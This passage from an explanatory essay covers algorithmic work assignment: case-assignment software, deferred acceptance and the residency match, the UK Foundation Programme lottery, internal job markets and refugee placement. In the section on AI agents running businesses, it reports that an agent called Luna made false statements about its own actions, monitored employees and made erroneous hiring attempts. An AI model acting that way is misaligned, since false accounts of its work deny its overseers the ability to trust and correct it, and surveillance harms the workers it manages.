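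The same software helped when managers chose which analyst got each case. It also suggested a completion date for each case, which the agency showed for only some cases. Showing the date raised the chance of finishing on time by about 5 percentage points among analysts whose managers assigned the work, but made almost no difference among those given the software's lists. Part of the gain may have come from analysts doing the dated cases first, although in the manager-assigned group, analysts with more dated cases also finished more of their work overall.

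### When workers believe an algorithm is in charge

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) kept the assignments the same and changed who seemed to make them, whereas the Peruvian experiment changed the assignments themselves. Workers in a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba collected goods from the shelves using pick lists. According to the Olin Blog of Washington University's business school, half of the workers got their lists from a machine, and the rest got them from a person who was secretly following the same algorithm. The experiment covered 4,486 lists.

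According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, workers who got their task lists from a machine thought the process was fairer and were 15.56% to 17.86% more efficient than workers who got them from a person. The same algorithm made both groups' lists, so better matching can't explain the difference. Bai attributes it to the workers' belief that the machine was fairer. A worker who suspects that the person handing out lists is saving the easy ones for friends has less reason to try hard.

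The results from Peru and China are compatible. An algorithm can seem fairer than a manager and still assign work less well, and matching workers to tasks matters more for complicated legal cases than for fetching goods from shelves. To get both benefits, an office could let managers correct the software's lists, but the gain in perceived fairness might disappear if staff saw those corrections as favouritism.

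Other studies have produced mixed results. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) notes that some found higher productivity when workers valued the consistency of AI, particularly if they expected human managers to be biased. If, as the paper's own experiment suggests, people accept less money from an AI manager without losing motivation, an employer could use an appearance of impartiality to keep wages down. UCLA Anderson Review quotes Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the framing of an assignment affects efficiency. In the warehouse, workers' opinion changed while the assignments stayed the same, so their satisfaction is a poor test of whether an algorithm is fair.

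### AI agents that manage staff

The systems described so far optimize an explicit formula. An AI agent built on a language model can instead receive a goal in ordinary words and decide for itself which messages to send, what to buy and whom to hire. In 2026, the San Francisco company Andon Labs gave two such agents real businesses with human staff.

An AI agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired people. It also made mistakes with employees' schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders.

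*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done in the shop, monitored employees and, because of system errors, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence on the details.

The other business is a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* reports that Mona was told to run the café profitably and hired two people after phone interviews. One of them, a barista named Grzelczak, said the pay was good. But Mona messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Sprudge, a coffee news site, also reports messages outside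 working hours, which it says are frowned upon in Sweden.

Mona's orders made extra work for the staff too. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes under the title *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Andon Labs says Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. In this case the café was better off because the baristas, who had knowledge of the kitchen that the system lacked, didn't simply obey it.

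Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 in about three weeks but had less than $5,000 of its original budget left. An employer in that position might soon struggle to pay its staff. At the San Francisco shop, at least, employees don't carry that risk, because Andon Labs formally employs Luna's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that the company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers. As the workers' employer, however, the company is responsible for the agent's decisions whether or not any person there made them.

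Responsibility is less clear in many ordinary workplaces. In the OECD's survey of managers, 28% of those using algorithmic tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, the most common concern they reported. Even with a legal employer, a barista whom the agent asks to buy supplies needs someone who can cancel the request before he spends his own money.

Some of the café's problems have simple technical fixes. An agent that has to recall a holiday request from an earlier conversation may miss it, but ordinary scheduling software stores an approved holiday as a constraint. Andon Labs could have the agent draw up rotas through such software, and could also block non-urgent messages outside working hours.

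## Matching people to posts from ranked preferences

An operator that matches people to posts from both sides' preference lists, as in the hospital match, doesn't need the estimates of shift costs or task times that scheduling software requires. The standard procedure is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. One side applies in order of preference. Each member of the other side holds its best applicant so far and rejects the rest. Matches become final only when the applications stop.

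Suppose three officers and three army units, each with one post to fill, submit these lists.

| Officer | Officer's ranking | Unit | Unit's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | X, Y, Z | X | c, a, b |
| b | X, Z, Y | Y | a, c, b |
| c | Y, X, Z | Z | a, b, c |

If the officers apply, a and b both apply to X first, and c applies to Y. Unit X prefers a to b, so it holds a and rejects b. Unit Y holds c. In the second round, b applies to Z, which has no other applicant. No officer is left to apply, so the matches become final: a-X, b-Z, c-Y.

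If the units apply instead, X applies to officer c, while Y and Z both apply to officer a. Officer a prefers Y and rejects Z, which then applies to officer b. The resulting matches are a-Y, b-Z and c-X.

Both results are stable matches, meaning no officer and unit would both prefer each other to what they got. In the first, b would rather have X, but X prefers a. In the second, a would rather have X and c would rather have Y, but X prefers c and Y prefers a. Officers a and c and units X and Y each get their first choice if their own side applies and their second choice if the other side does, while b gets Z either way. No other stable match exists here, so the operator's choice of which side applies determines who gains.

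### What Gale, Shapley and Roth proved

Gale and Shapley proved that a stable match always exists when two separate groups rank each other. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth, 2007) explains that the proof is the procedure itself. The procedure has to end, because no officer applies to the same unit twice. When it ends, any officer who would prefer another unit has already applied there and lost the post to someone the unit ranks higher.

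Without two separate groups to match, a stable matching may not exist. Suppose a police chief wants to pair four officers in two patrol cars. Officer 1 likes 2 best, 2 likes 3 best, 3 likes 1 best, and all three put officer 4 last. Whoever rides with 4 is the favourite of an officer in the other car, and the two of them would rather ride together, so no pairing is stable.

Gale and Shapley also proved that if nobody is indifferent between two options, everyone on the side that applies gets the best post they could have in any stable match. If this were false, some unit would have to reject an applicant it could have had in a stable match. Say the first time this happens, X turns down a for b. Until then, b has not lost any post that b could have had in a stable match, so b likes X at least as much as any such post. In the stable match that puts a in X, b would therefore rather be in X and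 X would rather have b, which contradicts that match being stable.

In the simple model, every stable match leaves the same people without a post, so a doctor who gets no job when one side applies would also get none when the other side does.

A procedure is strategy-proof for one side if nobody on that side can ever gain by misstating their preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the side that applies, because applicants lose nothing by trying for their favourite first. If their favourite rejects them, their next choice is still open, since no unit commits to anyone until the procedure ends. But Roth proved in 1982 that no procedure that always produces stable matches can be strategy-proof for both sides.

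In the example, the side that receives applications can gain by shortening its list. When the units apply, officer c can gain by listing only Y. Unit X is then rejected by c and applies to a, who leaves Y for X. Y then applies to c, who gets their first choice instead of their second. This is risky, because c would have ended up with no post if a had preferred Y to X. When the officers apply, unit Y can do the same thing by leaving c off its list.

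### What stability does not promise

A stable match rules out justified envy, which occurs when someone prefers another person's post to their own and the employer ranked them above that person. This is a narrow kind of fairness because it takes the rankings as given. If a hospital ranks women below equally good men, women will end up in worse posts, and the match will still be stable.

A stable match can also leave people less satisfied than they could be. In an example of Roth's, recast here as doctors and hospitals, doctor 1 gets hospital P but wants Q most, doctor 3 gets Q but wants P most, and doctor 2 gets R, his last choice. If 1 and 3 swapped, both would have their first choice and doctor 2 would be no worse off. But P ranks 2 above 3, so doctor 2 would have justified envy of doctor 3. Both hospitals would also get a doctor they like less. The rule against justified envy therefore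 protects the hospitals' rankings here, but it leaves two doctors worse off without helping the third.

Pay affects the match only if applicants consider it when they rank posts. How well the people assigned perform depends on how well those who rank applicants can predict performance. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance*, Davis, Greenberg and Jones (2023) point out that no theorem shows deferred acceptance to be the best way for an organization to assign its staff. They tested it in a randomized trial in the US Army and found no effect on officers' performance ratings.

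### The American residency match

The practical case for stability comes from markets that failed. By the 1940s, American hospitals and medical students were signing contracts two years before the job began, as each tried to get ahead of the rest. The match that replaced this practice in the early 1950s used a procedure equivalent to deferred acceptance, a decade before Gale and Shapley's paper. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes how the match was redesigned after doctors lost confidence in it.

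In the mid-1990s, students began to suspect that the algorithm favoured hospitals and to discuss ways of gaming it. Student groups and Ralph Nader's Public Citizen Health Research Group called for a change. The board of the NRMP, which runs the match, commissioned a new algorithm in autumn 1995, and Roth and Peranson designed one in which applicants propose to hospitals. The NRMP first used it in March 1998.

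Before the switch, they ran the old and new algorithms on the lists that applicants and programs had submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. The students were right about the direction of the bias, but only about one applicant in a thousand would have received a different post. So few were affected because doctors interview at a small fraction of the available programs and generally rank only those. In the three-officer example, the choice of side matters because a and c can each take the other's post. If c had never interviewed at X, the only stable match would be a-X, b-Z, c-Y.

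According to slides from ABFER, an Asian research network in finance and economics, about 95% of doctors took part in the NRMP match in its early decades, but participation then fell, particularly among married couples. Couples returned after the NRMP changed the algorithm to accommodate them.

Couples can make a stable match impossible. Suppose hospitals P and Q have one post each. Doctors d and e are a couple who will accept posts only if d gets P and e gets Q. Doctor f is single and prefers P to Q. Hospital P prefers d to f, and Q prefers f to e.

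If the couple gets both posts, Q and f would both prefer to be matched with each other. Once f moves to Q, the couple leaves and P is empty, so f moves there. Q is then empty and P prefers d to f, so the couple returns and the cycle repeats.

Gale and Shapley's proof that a stable matching always exists does not hold for markets with couples, and there was no theorem on how often this would matter. Roth and Peranson used computation on the NRMP's real lists to find out. They found that the simple theory was a good approximation and that both applicants and programs had little opportunity to gain by misreporting their preferences.

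### Does the match hold down pay?

A residency program sets the salary for a post before it submits its list. It can't raise its offer to one doctor when a rival program wants the same person, and critics argue that this keeps pay low. A Justice Department inquiry in the 1990s ended in a narrow settlement about the practices of family medicine directors. In 2002, residents brought an antitrust suit against the match. Congress passed a law in 2004 that protected the match from such claims, and the suit failed.

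Economic theory gives the residents some support. In Bulow and Levin's *Matching and Price Competition* (2006), hospitals that must set salaries before they know whom they will get compete less hard, so pay is lower and more uniform than it would be with individual offers. Salary data are less favourable to them. Niederle and Roth found in 2003 that fellowships, the training posts that follow residency, paid about the same in specialties with a match as in those without one.

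Agarwal's *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match* (2015) offers another explanation for low pay, which is that good training places are scarce and doctors accept less money to get one. He estimated that even in a competitive market, salaries would stay an average of at least $23,000 below the value of what residents produce. If he is right, abolishing the match would raise pay much less than adding training places would. The dispute has continued, and in May 2025 a U.S. House subcommittee held a hearing on the antitrust exemption.

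### Applicants who misstate their preferences anyway

Applicants in the redesigned match have no reason to lie about their preferences, at least in the simple model, but some people lie even where honesty is clearly best. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer's *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment* describes an unusually clear case from a match for graduate psychology places in Israel. Applicants could rank the same program twice, once with funding and once without. Many ranked the unfunded place above the funded one, although the organizers had told them that the funding had no conditions and that nobody would see their lists.

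An applicant who ranks the funded place first and doesn't get it is still considered for the unfunded one, just as if they had ranked it first. Applicants who reversed the order could therefore only lose money. Weaker applicants reversed it more often, perhaps because they feared that asking for funding would hurt their chances of getting in.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) gave 1,714 American medical students an online task similar to the residency match, with money at stake, and 23% misstated their preferences. An online task differs from a career decision, but the students had good reason to understand the procedure because they had just taken part in the real match.

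People may not learn from experience to avoid this mistake, because it often doesn't change which post they get. In the three-officer example, b might list Z first, believing that X is out of reach. Officer b gets Z either way and may conclude that the caution helped. But if officer a had dropped out, b would have got X with an honest ranking and Z with the cautious one.

People also make deals outside the procedure. Davis and colleagues cite studies in which doctors and program directors reported frequent contact about rankings after interviews, although the NRMP's code of conduct prohibits it. They also note that 46% of doctors in the 2020 match got the program they ranked first, even though surveys suggest that doctors have similar preferences. Informal agreements may explain part of that figure. Interviews surely explain part of it too, since doctors usually rank another program first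 if their favourite didn't invite them.

### The UK Foundation Programme

New doctors in Britain spend their first two years in the UK Foundation Programme. A single national ranking determines applicants' priority at every regional foundation school, so the schools don't rank applicants themselves. Until the 2023 intake, this ranking combined performance at medical school with a situational judgement test, an exam on how to act in difficult situations at work. Since 2024, a computer has generated each applicant's rank without regard to performance.

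*Time for preference-informed foundation allocation?* (2022) supported the change in a medical journal, arguing that ranking students against each other encouraged competition among future colleagues and that students from ethnic minorities had consistently scored lower on the judgement test between 2013 and 2020. Parallel Parliament's *Junior Doctors' Foundation Programme* (2026), a transcript of a debate among MPs, records that 66% of the more than 14,500 responses to a consultation favoured the new system. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, also preferred it to the old one, but its *Foundation Programme Allocation Review* (2023) called it a temporary measure.

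The UK Foundation Programme Office's guide *Allocation to a Foundation School* describes an algorithm that goes through its ranked list of applicants twice. On the first pass, it gives each applicant their first choice if there is still room, and otherwise skips them. On the second pass, it gives each remaining applicant their highest choice that still has room.

The two passes give more people their first choice than a single pass would, but they can leave others much worse off. Suppose three schools have one place each. Students 1 and 2 both rank them London, Severn, Trent, and student 3 ranks them Severn, Trent, London. A single pass gives London to student 1, Severn to student 2 and Trent to student 3, so one student gets their first choice and two get their second. With two passes, the first gives London to student 1, skips student 2 because London is taken, and gives Severn to student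 3. The second gives Trent to student 2, so two students get their first choice and one gets their last.

UKFPO's *Comparison of Foundation Programme allocation results* (2026) shows a similar pattern in the first year of the new system.

| Intake | First choice | Top two | Top five | Below tenth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (merit ranking) | 71.0% | 85.6% | 95.0% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 75.4% | 82.9% | 92.4% | 2.1% |
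| 2025 | 83.8% | 88.5% | 95.2% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 82.3% | 88.3% | 94.9% | 0.7% |

In the debate, the health minister Stephen Kinnock defended the system by comparing 82% in 2026 with 71% in 2023. But 2023 was the worst year on record for the old system, which had averaged about 75% since 2017, and the new system only matched that average in its first year. The big rise came in 2025, when the algorithm was the same as in 2024, so changes in what students listed or in the places available must have caused it. The 2026 figures also leave out applicants who were still on a reserve list when the main results came out.

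### Why the first-choice rate can mislead

Some students may have learned to list safer choices. Peter Prinsley, an MP and surgeon, said in the debate that students put down schools they think they can get instead of the ones they want. The two-pass rule gives them a reason to do this, because popular schools fill up on the first pass.

UKFPO's *UK Foundation Programme 2027 First preference ratios* (2026) gives students the ratio of first choices to places in each region. In one recent year, West Midlands Central had 1.43 first choices for each place, Scotland had 1.13, and West Midlands North had 0.55. A student who listed West Midlands Central first therefore had roughly a 70% chance of getting it, compared with 88% for Scotland.

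Suppose a student values West Midlands Central at 10, Scotland at 9 and whatever is left after the first pass at 2. Listing West Midlands Central first gives an average value of 0.70 × 10 + 0.30 × 2 = 7.6, while listing Scotland first gives 0.88 × 9 + 0.12 × 2 = 8.2. The student does better by misstating their order, and if they get Scotland, it counts as a first choice in the official figures. With a single pass, listing the true order would be best, because a student who missed West Midlands Central could still get Scotland if it had room when their turn came.

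Ortega (2025), in *Asymptotic Equilibrium Analysis of the Boston Mechanism*, studies a system once common in school admissions that also makes first-choice assignments final before considering second choices. If students rank many schools at random and honestly, 63% get their first choice, because about 37% of schools are nobody's favourite. But if every student submits the ranking that serves them best given what the others submit, the share who get their true favourite shrinks towards zero as the market grows. The British system differs in important ways, since it has only 18 schools and nobody knows their own rank when they choose. Ortega's result is a reason to distrust the 82%, but it doesn't show how much lower the true figure is.

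### The doctors' objections

In *UK Foundation Programme recruitment* (2024), the BMA complained that more students were getting their lowest choices and asked for an algorithm that prioritises top-five placements over first choices. The 2024 results justified the complaint. Manton-Roseblade and Williams (2025), in *UK foundation programme recruitment needs urgent change*, describe a student who learned from a short automated email that he was going to his eighteenth and last choice. By 2026, the share of applicants placed below their tenth choice was lower than under the merit ranking, so the objection is now much weaker.

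Another unresolved objection is that the algorithm uses the same rank at every stage, as students compete first for a school, then in many cases for a group of hospitals, and finally for a specific programme. Someone with a bad draw is near the back of the queue each time. Since 2023 the BMA has asked for the order to be reversed after the first stage, or for a new draw. Either change would spread the luck more evenly without any need to judge who deserves what.

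Couples who link their applications do worse on average than people who apply alone, because the algorithm uses the lower of their two ranks. The lower of two random ranks is on average two-thirds of the way down the list, compared with halfway for a single applicant's rank. If no school has two places left, the algorithm breaks the link and runs the whole allocation again.

Many doctors object to the lottery itself. *UK foundation doctors perceptions of preference informed allocation* (2026) surveyed 1,340 first-year doctors, 13.8% of those eligible. Most disagreed that the system was equitable, but were glad to have avoided the judgement test. Of the respondents, 75.2% had got their first choice, almost exactly the official share for 2024, which suggests that doctors with a grievance were not much more likely to reply. Older, international and minority-ethnic graduates viewed the system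 more favourably than young, white and UK-trained ones.

Prinsley told MPs that "random is not fair", and described a student who came top of his year at Cambridge, was offered a post in Northern Ireland and left medicine for consulting. He would let medical schools arrange the first year, since they know who has children or a sick parent to look after. That would take people's circumstances into account but bring back the lack of standardization that the reform was meant to address. A merit ranking is also worse for patients in the least popular regions, who get the doctors with the lowest scores. A lottery spreads strong and weak students more evenly.

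The government has changed who gets priority but not the algorithm. A 2026 law puts graduates of UK medical schools ahead of most others. UKFPO's *UKFP 2026 Reserve Allocation Update* (2026) reports that 188 applicants still had no place after the final round in August. In April 2026, ministers also promised to place more trainees from disadvantaged backgrounds close to home. Parallel Parliament's *Doctors* (2026) records a minister's answer that the National Health Service in England was reviewing the allocation method, with no date set for the result. UKFPO's *Allocation to the 2027 Foundation Programme* confirms that the two-pass method will stay the same for the next intake.

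### When there are too many options to rank

A student can rank 18 foundation schools by hand. Ranking individual programmes is harder because they differ in hospital, specialty and the order of placements, and the BMA suggested in 2023 that students would need a digital tool to filter them. Ranking every option becomes impractical when people care about combinations. For example, a nurse who works five of a week's 21 shifts has 20,349 possible weeks to compare.

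Universities face the same problem when they assign courses, and researchers have tested whether software can help. In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (2024), Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues start with the scores that students give to courses, which often contain mistakes. A model estimates each student's preferences from these scores. The student then chooses between pairs of full timetables, and the model updates its estimate after each choice. In simulations, ten such choices raised students' average benefit by 7% to 11%, and that of the worst-off student by 17% to 29%.

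A language model can further reduce the number of questions people must answer. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues have students describe what they want in ordinary words, and a language model answers the comparison questions for them. This made the allocation up to 20% more efficient in their experiments. A nurse could likewise write that she can't work on Tuesday evenings and hates a night shift followed by an early start, and the model would use this to answer the comparison questions for her.

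An error by the model has the same effect as a misstated preference, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for people who submit their true rankings and can't correct a list that the model got wrong. The operator may also benefit from the errors. A health service that struggles to fill posts in one region would gain from an assistant that ranks that region a little too high, and few applicants would notice in a list of several hundred programmes. Applicants could protect themselves by using an assistant that the operator doesn't control and checking at least the top of the list before they submit it.

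## Employer value against worker preference inside organizations

A company that fills its own jobs, unlike the organization that runs the hospital match, has a stake in who works where, because the same person can be far more useful in one job than in another. If the company matches staff from their preference lists, it may place some of them where they are less useful, but if it ignores the lists, people may quit or put in less effort.

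Cowgill and colleagues use their model, in which workers and managers can leave a match they dislike, to compare the two approaches. In the simplest version, what people like has nothing to do with what is valuable to the firm. The firm's favourite match is then no more popular than a random one, and a match made from preferences is no more productive than a random one. The firm should assign people itself if

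V(firm's choice) / V(random) ≥ R(preferences) / R(random),

where V is the value of the assignments if everyone stays, and R is the share of pairs in which both people stay. The left side is the gain in output when the firm chooses, and the right side is the gain in retention when the staff do.

If everyone does every job equally well, the left side is 1 and the firm loses nothing by following people's wishes. The firm also gains nothing by overriding those wishes if executives can't tell who is good at what. The right side is large when unhappy staff can easily find work elsewhere. This may be why Google opened an internal job market in 2014, even though it regularly appeared on lists of the best places to work. The formula covers only quitting, but some people stay and slack off, which is another reason to honour preferences.

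### A software company's internal job market

Cowgill and colleagues studied the internal job market of a Fortune 500 software company that used to keep employees on the same team indefinitely. The company then introduced fixed terms that averaged a year. When their terms ended, workers ranked the teams with openings, the teams' managers ranked the workers, and a deferred acceptance algorithm matched workers to teams. The data cover 318 workers and 517 managers.

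The company's analysts scored each pairing of worker and job by using the worker's skills and experience and the job's requirements to predict results such as sales revenue, bug-free code and customer satisfaction. They then adjusted the weights using feedback from senior executives, so the score measures what the executives wanted, which was not necessarily what was best for the business. The researchers found that workers with higher scores performed more of their job's required skills well. This is weaker support for the score than higher sales would be, because the score was based on skills and requirements.

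The table compares the match that maximizes the score with three others. In the last column, 1 is a worker's first choice.

| Match | Average score | Average place on workers' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's best | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| Deferred acceptance | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| Random | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| Worst for the firm | 0.38 | 3.5 |

The match based on preferences was 5% more valuable to the firm than a random one, compared with 33% for the firm's best match. The table's last column understates how much the staff would have lost, because people ranked only about a tenth of their options and the table treats all the others as tied for the next place. Under the firm's best match, 88% would have received an unranked option, compared with 6% under deferred acceptance.

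If 95% of the pairs formed from preferences stay together, the model implies that the company would still do better to assign people itself as long as at least 75% of its own pairs lasted. The true threshold is higher because this calculation leaves out the cost of replacing people. Nobody knows how many people would have left under the company's best match, because the company never imposed it. Cowgill and colleagues don't call either method a mistake.

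One reason for the gap is that good workers and good managers chose each other. Suppose a strong manager's project is worth 90 with a strong worker and 80 with a weak one, while a weak manager's project is worth 70 with the strong worker and 30 with the weak one. If everyone wants to be as productive as possible, the two strong people pair up and the total is 90 + 30 = 120. Separating them would give 80 + 70 = 150. The company's score followed this pattern. If all its staff had sought their own most productive match, the result would have been 24% better than random, still short of 33%.

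Workers also preferred jobs that would teach them new skills, about 85% of which were useful to other employers too. The company's score was higher for people who could already do the job well. But someone who learns on the job may be worth more to the company in two years if they stay, so the score may overstate what the company loses by letting people choose their jobs.

### Postings as a reward

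Organizations can also improve people's performance by making them earn their choice of post. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested this with 525 property tax inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan, where civil service rules leave little room for bonuses or early promotion. Each inspector runs a tax district called a circle. The researchers randomly divided the circles into groups of about ten, then randomly chose half the groups for the scheme.

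At the start of the year, inspectors in the chosen groups learned that they would be ranked by the improvement in their circle's tax revenue or, in some groups, its tax assessments. At the end of the year, they chose from their group's circles in order of rank, best performer first. Inspectors had no reason to hide their preferences, because each took the circle they liked best among those left. The other groups kept the usual system of postings. In the second year, the researchers drew the groups for the scheme again.

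Revenue was about 5% higher in the chosen groups in the first year and about 9% higher in the second, which means it grew 41% and 30% faster than in the other groups. The first-year gain must have come from extra effort, since nobody had moved yet. In an earlier trial in largely the same places, paying inspectors a share of the extra revenue had raised collections by about 9%, but those payments cost the government money.

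The incentive is stronger for some inspectors than for others. An inspector whose favourite circle nobody else wants will get it anyway, and one who is certain to finish last has little reason to try harder. Khan and colleagues asked the inspectors for their preferences beforehand, and those with the most to gain, according to their model, did improve more.

High performers mostly preferred larger circles, which suited the tax department. In a school system, the best teachers might instead choose the pupils who need them least. The scheme also worked no better on inspectors who took part two years in a row than on those who took part once. Repeat participants may have learned where they were likely to rank, or been discouraged by having to defend a post they had just won. Khan and colleagues suggest using such schemes only periodically.

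Collusion between inspectors and taxpayers is thought to be common in Punjab, so inspectors may prefer some circles because they can collect more bribes there. The paper counts such future gains as a source of motivation, but a department that motivates inspectors with them rewards good work with a better opportunity for corruption.

### Assigning people by predicted outcome

An organization with enough records of past assignments and their results can train a model to predict how each new arrival would do in each place. An optimizer then chooses the assignment with the highest predicted total. As an example, the table shows three refugee families' predicted chances of finding work in each of three towns. Each town has room for one family.

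| Family | Town P | Town Q | Town R | Family's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 60% | P, Q, R |
| 2 | 70% | 40% | 30% | P, Q, R |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 40% | R, Q, P |

The optimizer assigns family 1 to R (its last choice), family 2 to P and family 3 to Q, for an average of 63%.

Researchers at Stanford and ETH Zurich developed GeoMatch, a tool that places refugees this way. According to LMU Munich's *Refugee Integration through Algorithmic Location Matching*, pilots began in Switzerland in 2020, the United States in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swiss pilot, the first randomized trial of the method.

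The Swiss system had a separate model for each of the 26 cantons. The models used a few basic facts, such as age, nationality and native language, but had no data on education or past jobs. Refugees are placed as they arrive, one person or family at a time, so the software also simulated future arrivals to avoid filling places that later refugees might need more.

Between January 2020 and June 2023, about half of 2,000 cases received the algorithm's recommendation. For the rest, the recommendation was a random canton that met the same quotas, which is close to how Switzerland normally places refugees. Neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had produced the recommendation, and officers followed it 97% of the time. Each group had its own identical set of places, so the algorithm could improve results only by choosing better who went where, not by sending more people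 to cantons with plenty of jobs.

In the comparison group, adults worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33), or a little over three weeks of extra work per adult. The gap grew with time. After 36 months, 47.7% of cases in the comparison group had someone in work, and the algorithm added 5.2 points.

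The algorithm made no detectable difference for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, but it raised the share of months worked by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. Bansak and colleagues think the early predictions failed because the models were trained on job-market data from before the pandemic. They had not planned to compare the two periods, though they had warned that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. They estimate that running the algorithm costs 50 Swiss francs per adult and leaves the government about 1,300 francs better off over three years, excluding the cost of developing the software.

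Refugees in both groups had no say in where they were placed, apart from narrow exceptions such as close family ties or health needs, and Swiss law restricts moves between cantons. The trial can show that more of them worked, but not whether they were happier with where they lived. It also can't rule out that some did worse than they would have elsewhere. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Dutch pilot, found that refugees and reception officers became less able to contest placements, and it called for the Netherlands to reconsider using the tool.

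### Honouring preferences above a floor

Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller (2019), in *Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching*, propose a compromise in which the government sets a floor for the average predicted outcome and families choose places in random order. Each family gets its favourite place that still has room, as long as everyone else can still be placed with the average at or above the floor. Families can rank just a few places. If a family can't get any place it ranked, it waits until the end, when the software places all the remaining families to make the average as high as possible.

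Suppose the floor in the example is 50% and family 1 chooses first. It wants P, but the average could then be at most 37%, so the software offers Q, its second choice. Families 2 and 3 get their first choices, P and R, and the average is 53%. Family 3 has only a 40% chance of finding work, because the floor applies to the average, not to each family.

A family can't gain by misstating its ranking, because its own ranking doesn't affect which places are open when its turn comes. But a family might gain by misstating the facts behind the predictions. If family 1's record gave it a 60% chance in P, the average could still reach 50% and the family would get P.

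Acharya and colleagues simulated the rule for 561 refugee families who arrived in the United States in 2016. With a low floor, 25% of families got one of their top three places and the predicted employment rate was 41%. With the highest possible floor, 15% got one of their top three and predicted employment was 52%. The actual employment rate was 34%. Even with the low floor, part of the predicted employment rate was due to optimization, because the simulation used only each family's top ten choices. With full rankings, it was 36%.

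Nobody had asked these families where they wanted to live, so the researchers inferred their preferences from the places that similar refugees had tended to leave. These inferred preferences were almost uncorrelated with where the families were likely to find work. Acharya and colleagues suggest telling refugees about their job prospects before they rank places, which could bring their preferences closer to where they are likely to find work. Re:Match, a small German project, has used refugees' actual preferences alongside data. Its *Transition to Stability* (2025) describes moving 78 displaced Ukrainians from Poland to six German municipalities in 2023.

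### When past placements mislead

The employment rates in that simulation are predictions, which can be badly wrong when they are learned from past placements that someone chose carefully. Suppose motivated refugees have a 70% chance of finding work in any town and others have a 30% chance. Placement officers can see who is motivated but don't record it. They send most of the motivated nurses to town A and most of the motivated builders to town B, while most of the less motivated nurses go to town B and most of the less motivated builders go to town A.

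If 90% of the nurses in A are motivated but only 10% of those in B are, then in the records 66% of nurses in A and 34% of nurses in B find work. The figures are reversed for builders. A model trained on these records will recommend sending all nurses to A and all builders to B, and predict that 66% will find work. If half of each profession is motivated, only 50% will find work, as before. More data of the same kind would not help, since the records don't include motivation.

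Companies have the same problem when managers pick the people they expect to do well. The analysts at the software company knew this, and in earlier work they had used the fact that new employees' projects depended on their start dates, so similar people who started days apart could end up in very different jobs. Cowgill and colleagues could not check how well the final score dealt with the problem.

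Random past placements remove this bias but leave another, known as the winner's curse. Suppose several groups of refugees have a 40% chance of finding work in either of two towns. In small samples, one town will look better for each group by luck, perhaps 45% against 35%. An optimizer that always picks the better-looking town will predict 45% employment, but the true rate is still 40%.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated refugee data in which no placement method could beat random placement. The optimized placement still appeared to raise employment by around 60% when judged by the predictions of the model used to choose it. A common safeguard is to evaluate placements with a second model trained on separate data. They show that this can also fail, because both models may make the same simplifications and therefore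 the same errors.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded by re-estimating the gains for the United States. One of their methods uses only the real outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those in towns that received few people. On the original data, it put the gain at 14 percentage points, close to the 13 the model had predicted, but the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 29. On newer data, the estimate was 4 points, with an interval from −7 to 16. The method also assumes that officers had not placed people according to how well they were likely to do, an assumption the researchers based partly on conversations with the resettlement agency.

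The Swiss trial doesn't need that assumption, because it randomized which refugees got the algorithm's recommendation. An earlier calculation from Swiss records predicted that optimized placement would raise employment by 11 percentage points. In the trial, individual employment after three years rose by 4.6 points. Overoptimistic predictions may explain some of the shortfall, but the earlier calculation also ignored the nationality quotas and placed a whole year's arrivals at once. For refugees placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted that placement under the trial's restrictions would add 3.0 points to the share of months worked, and the measured gain was 3.9. The model also predicted a gain for those placed in 2020 and 2021, but the trial detected none.

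## How armed forces assign people to branches and posts

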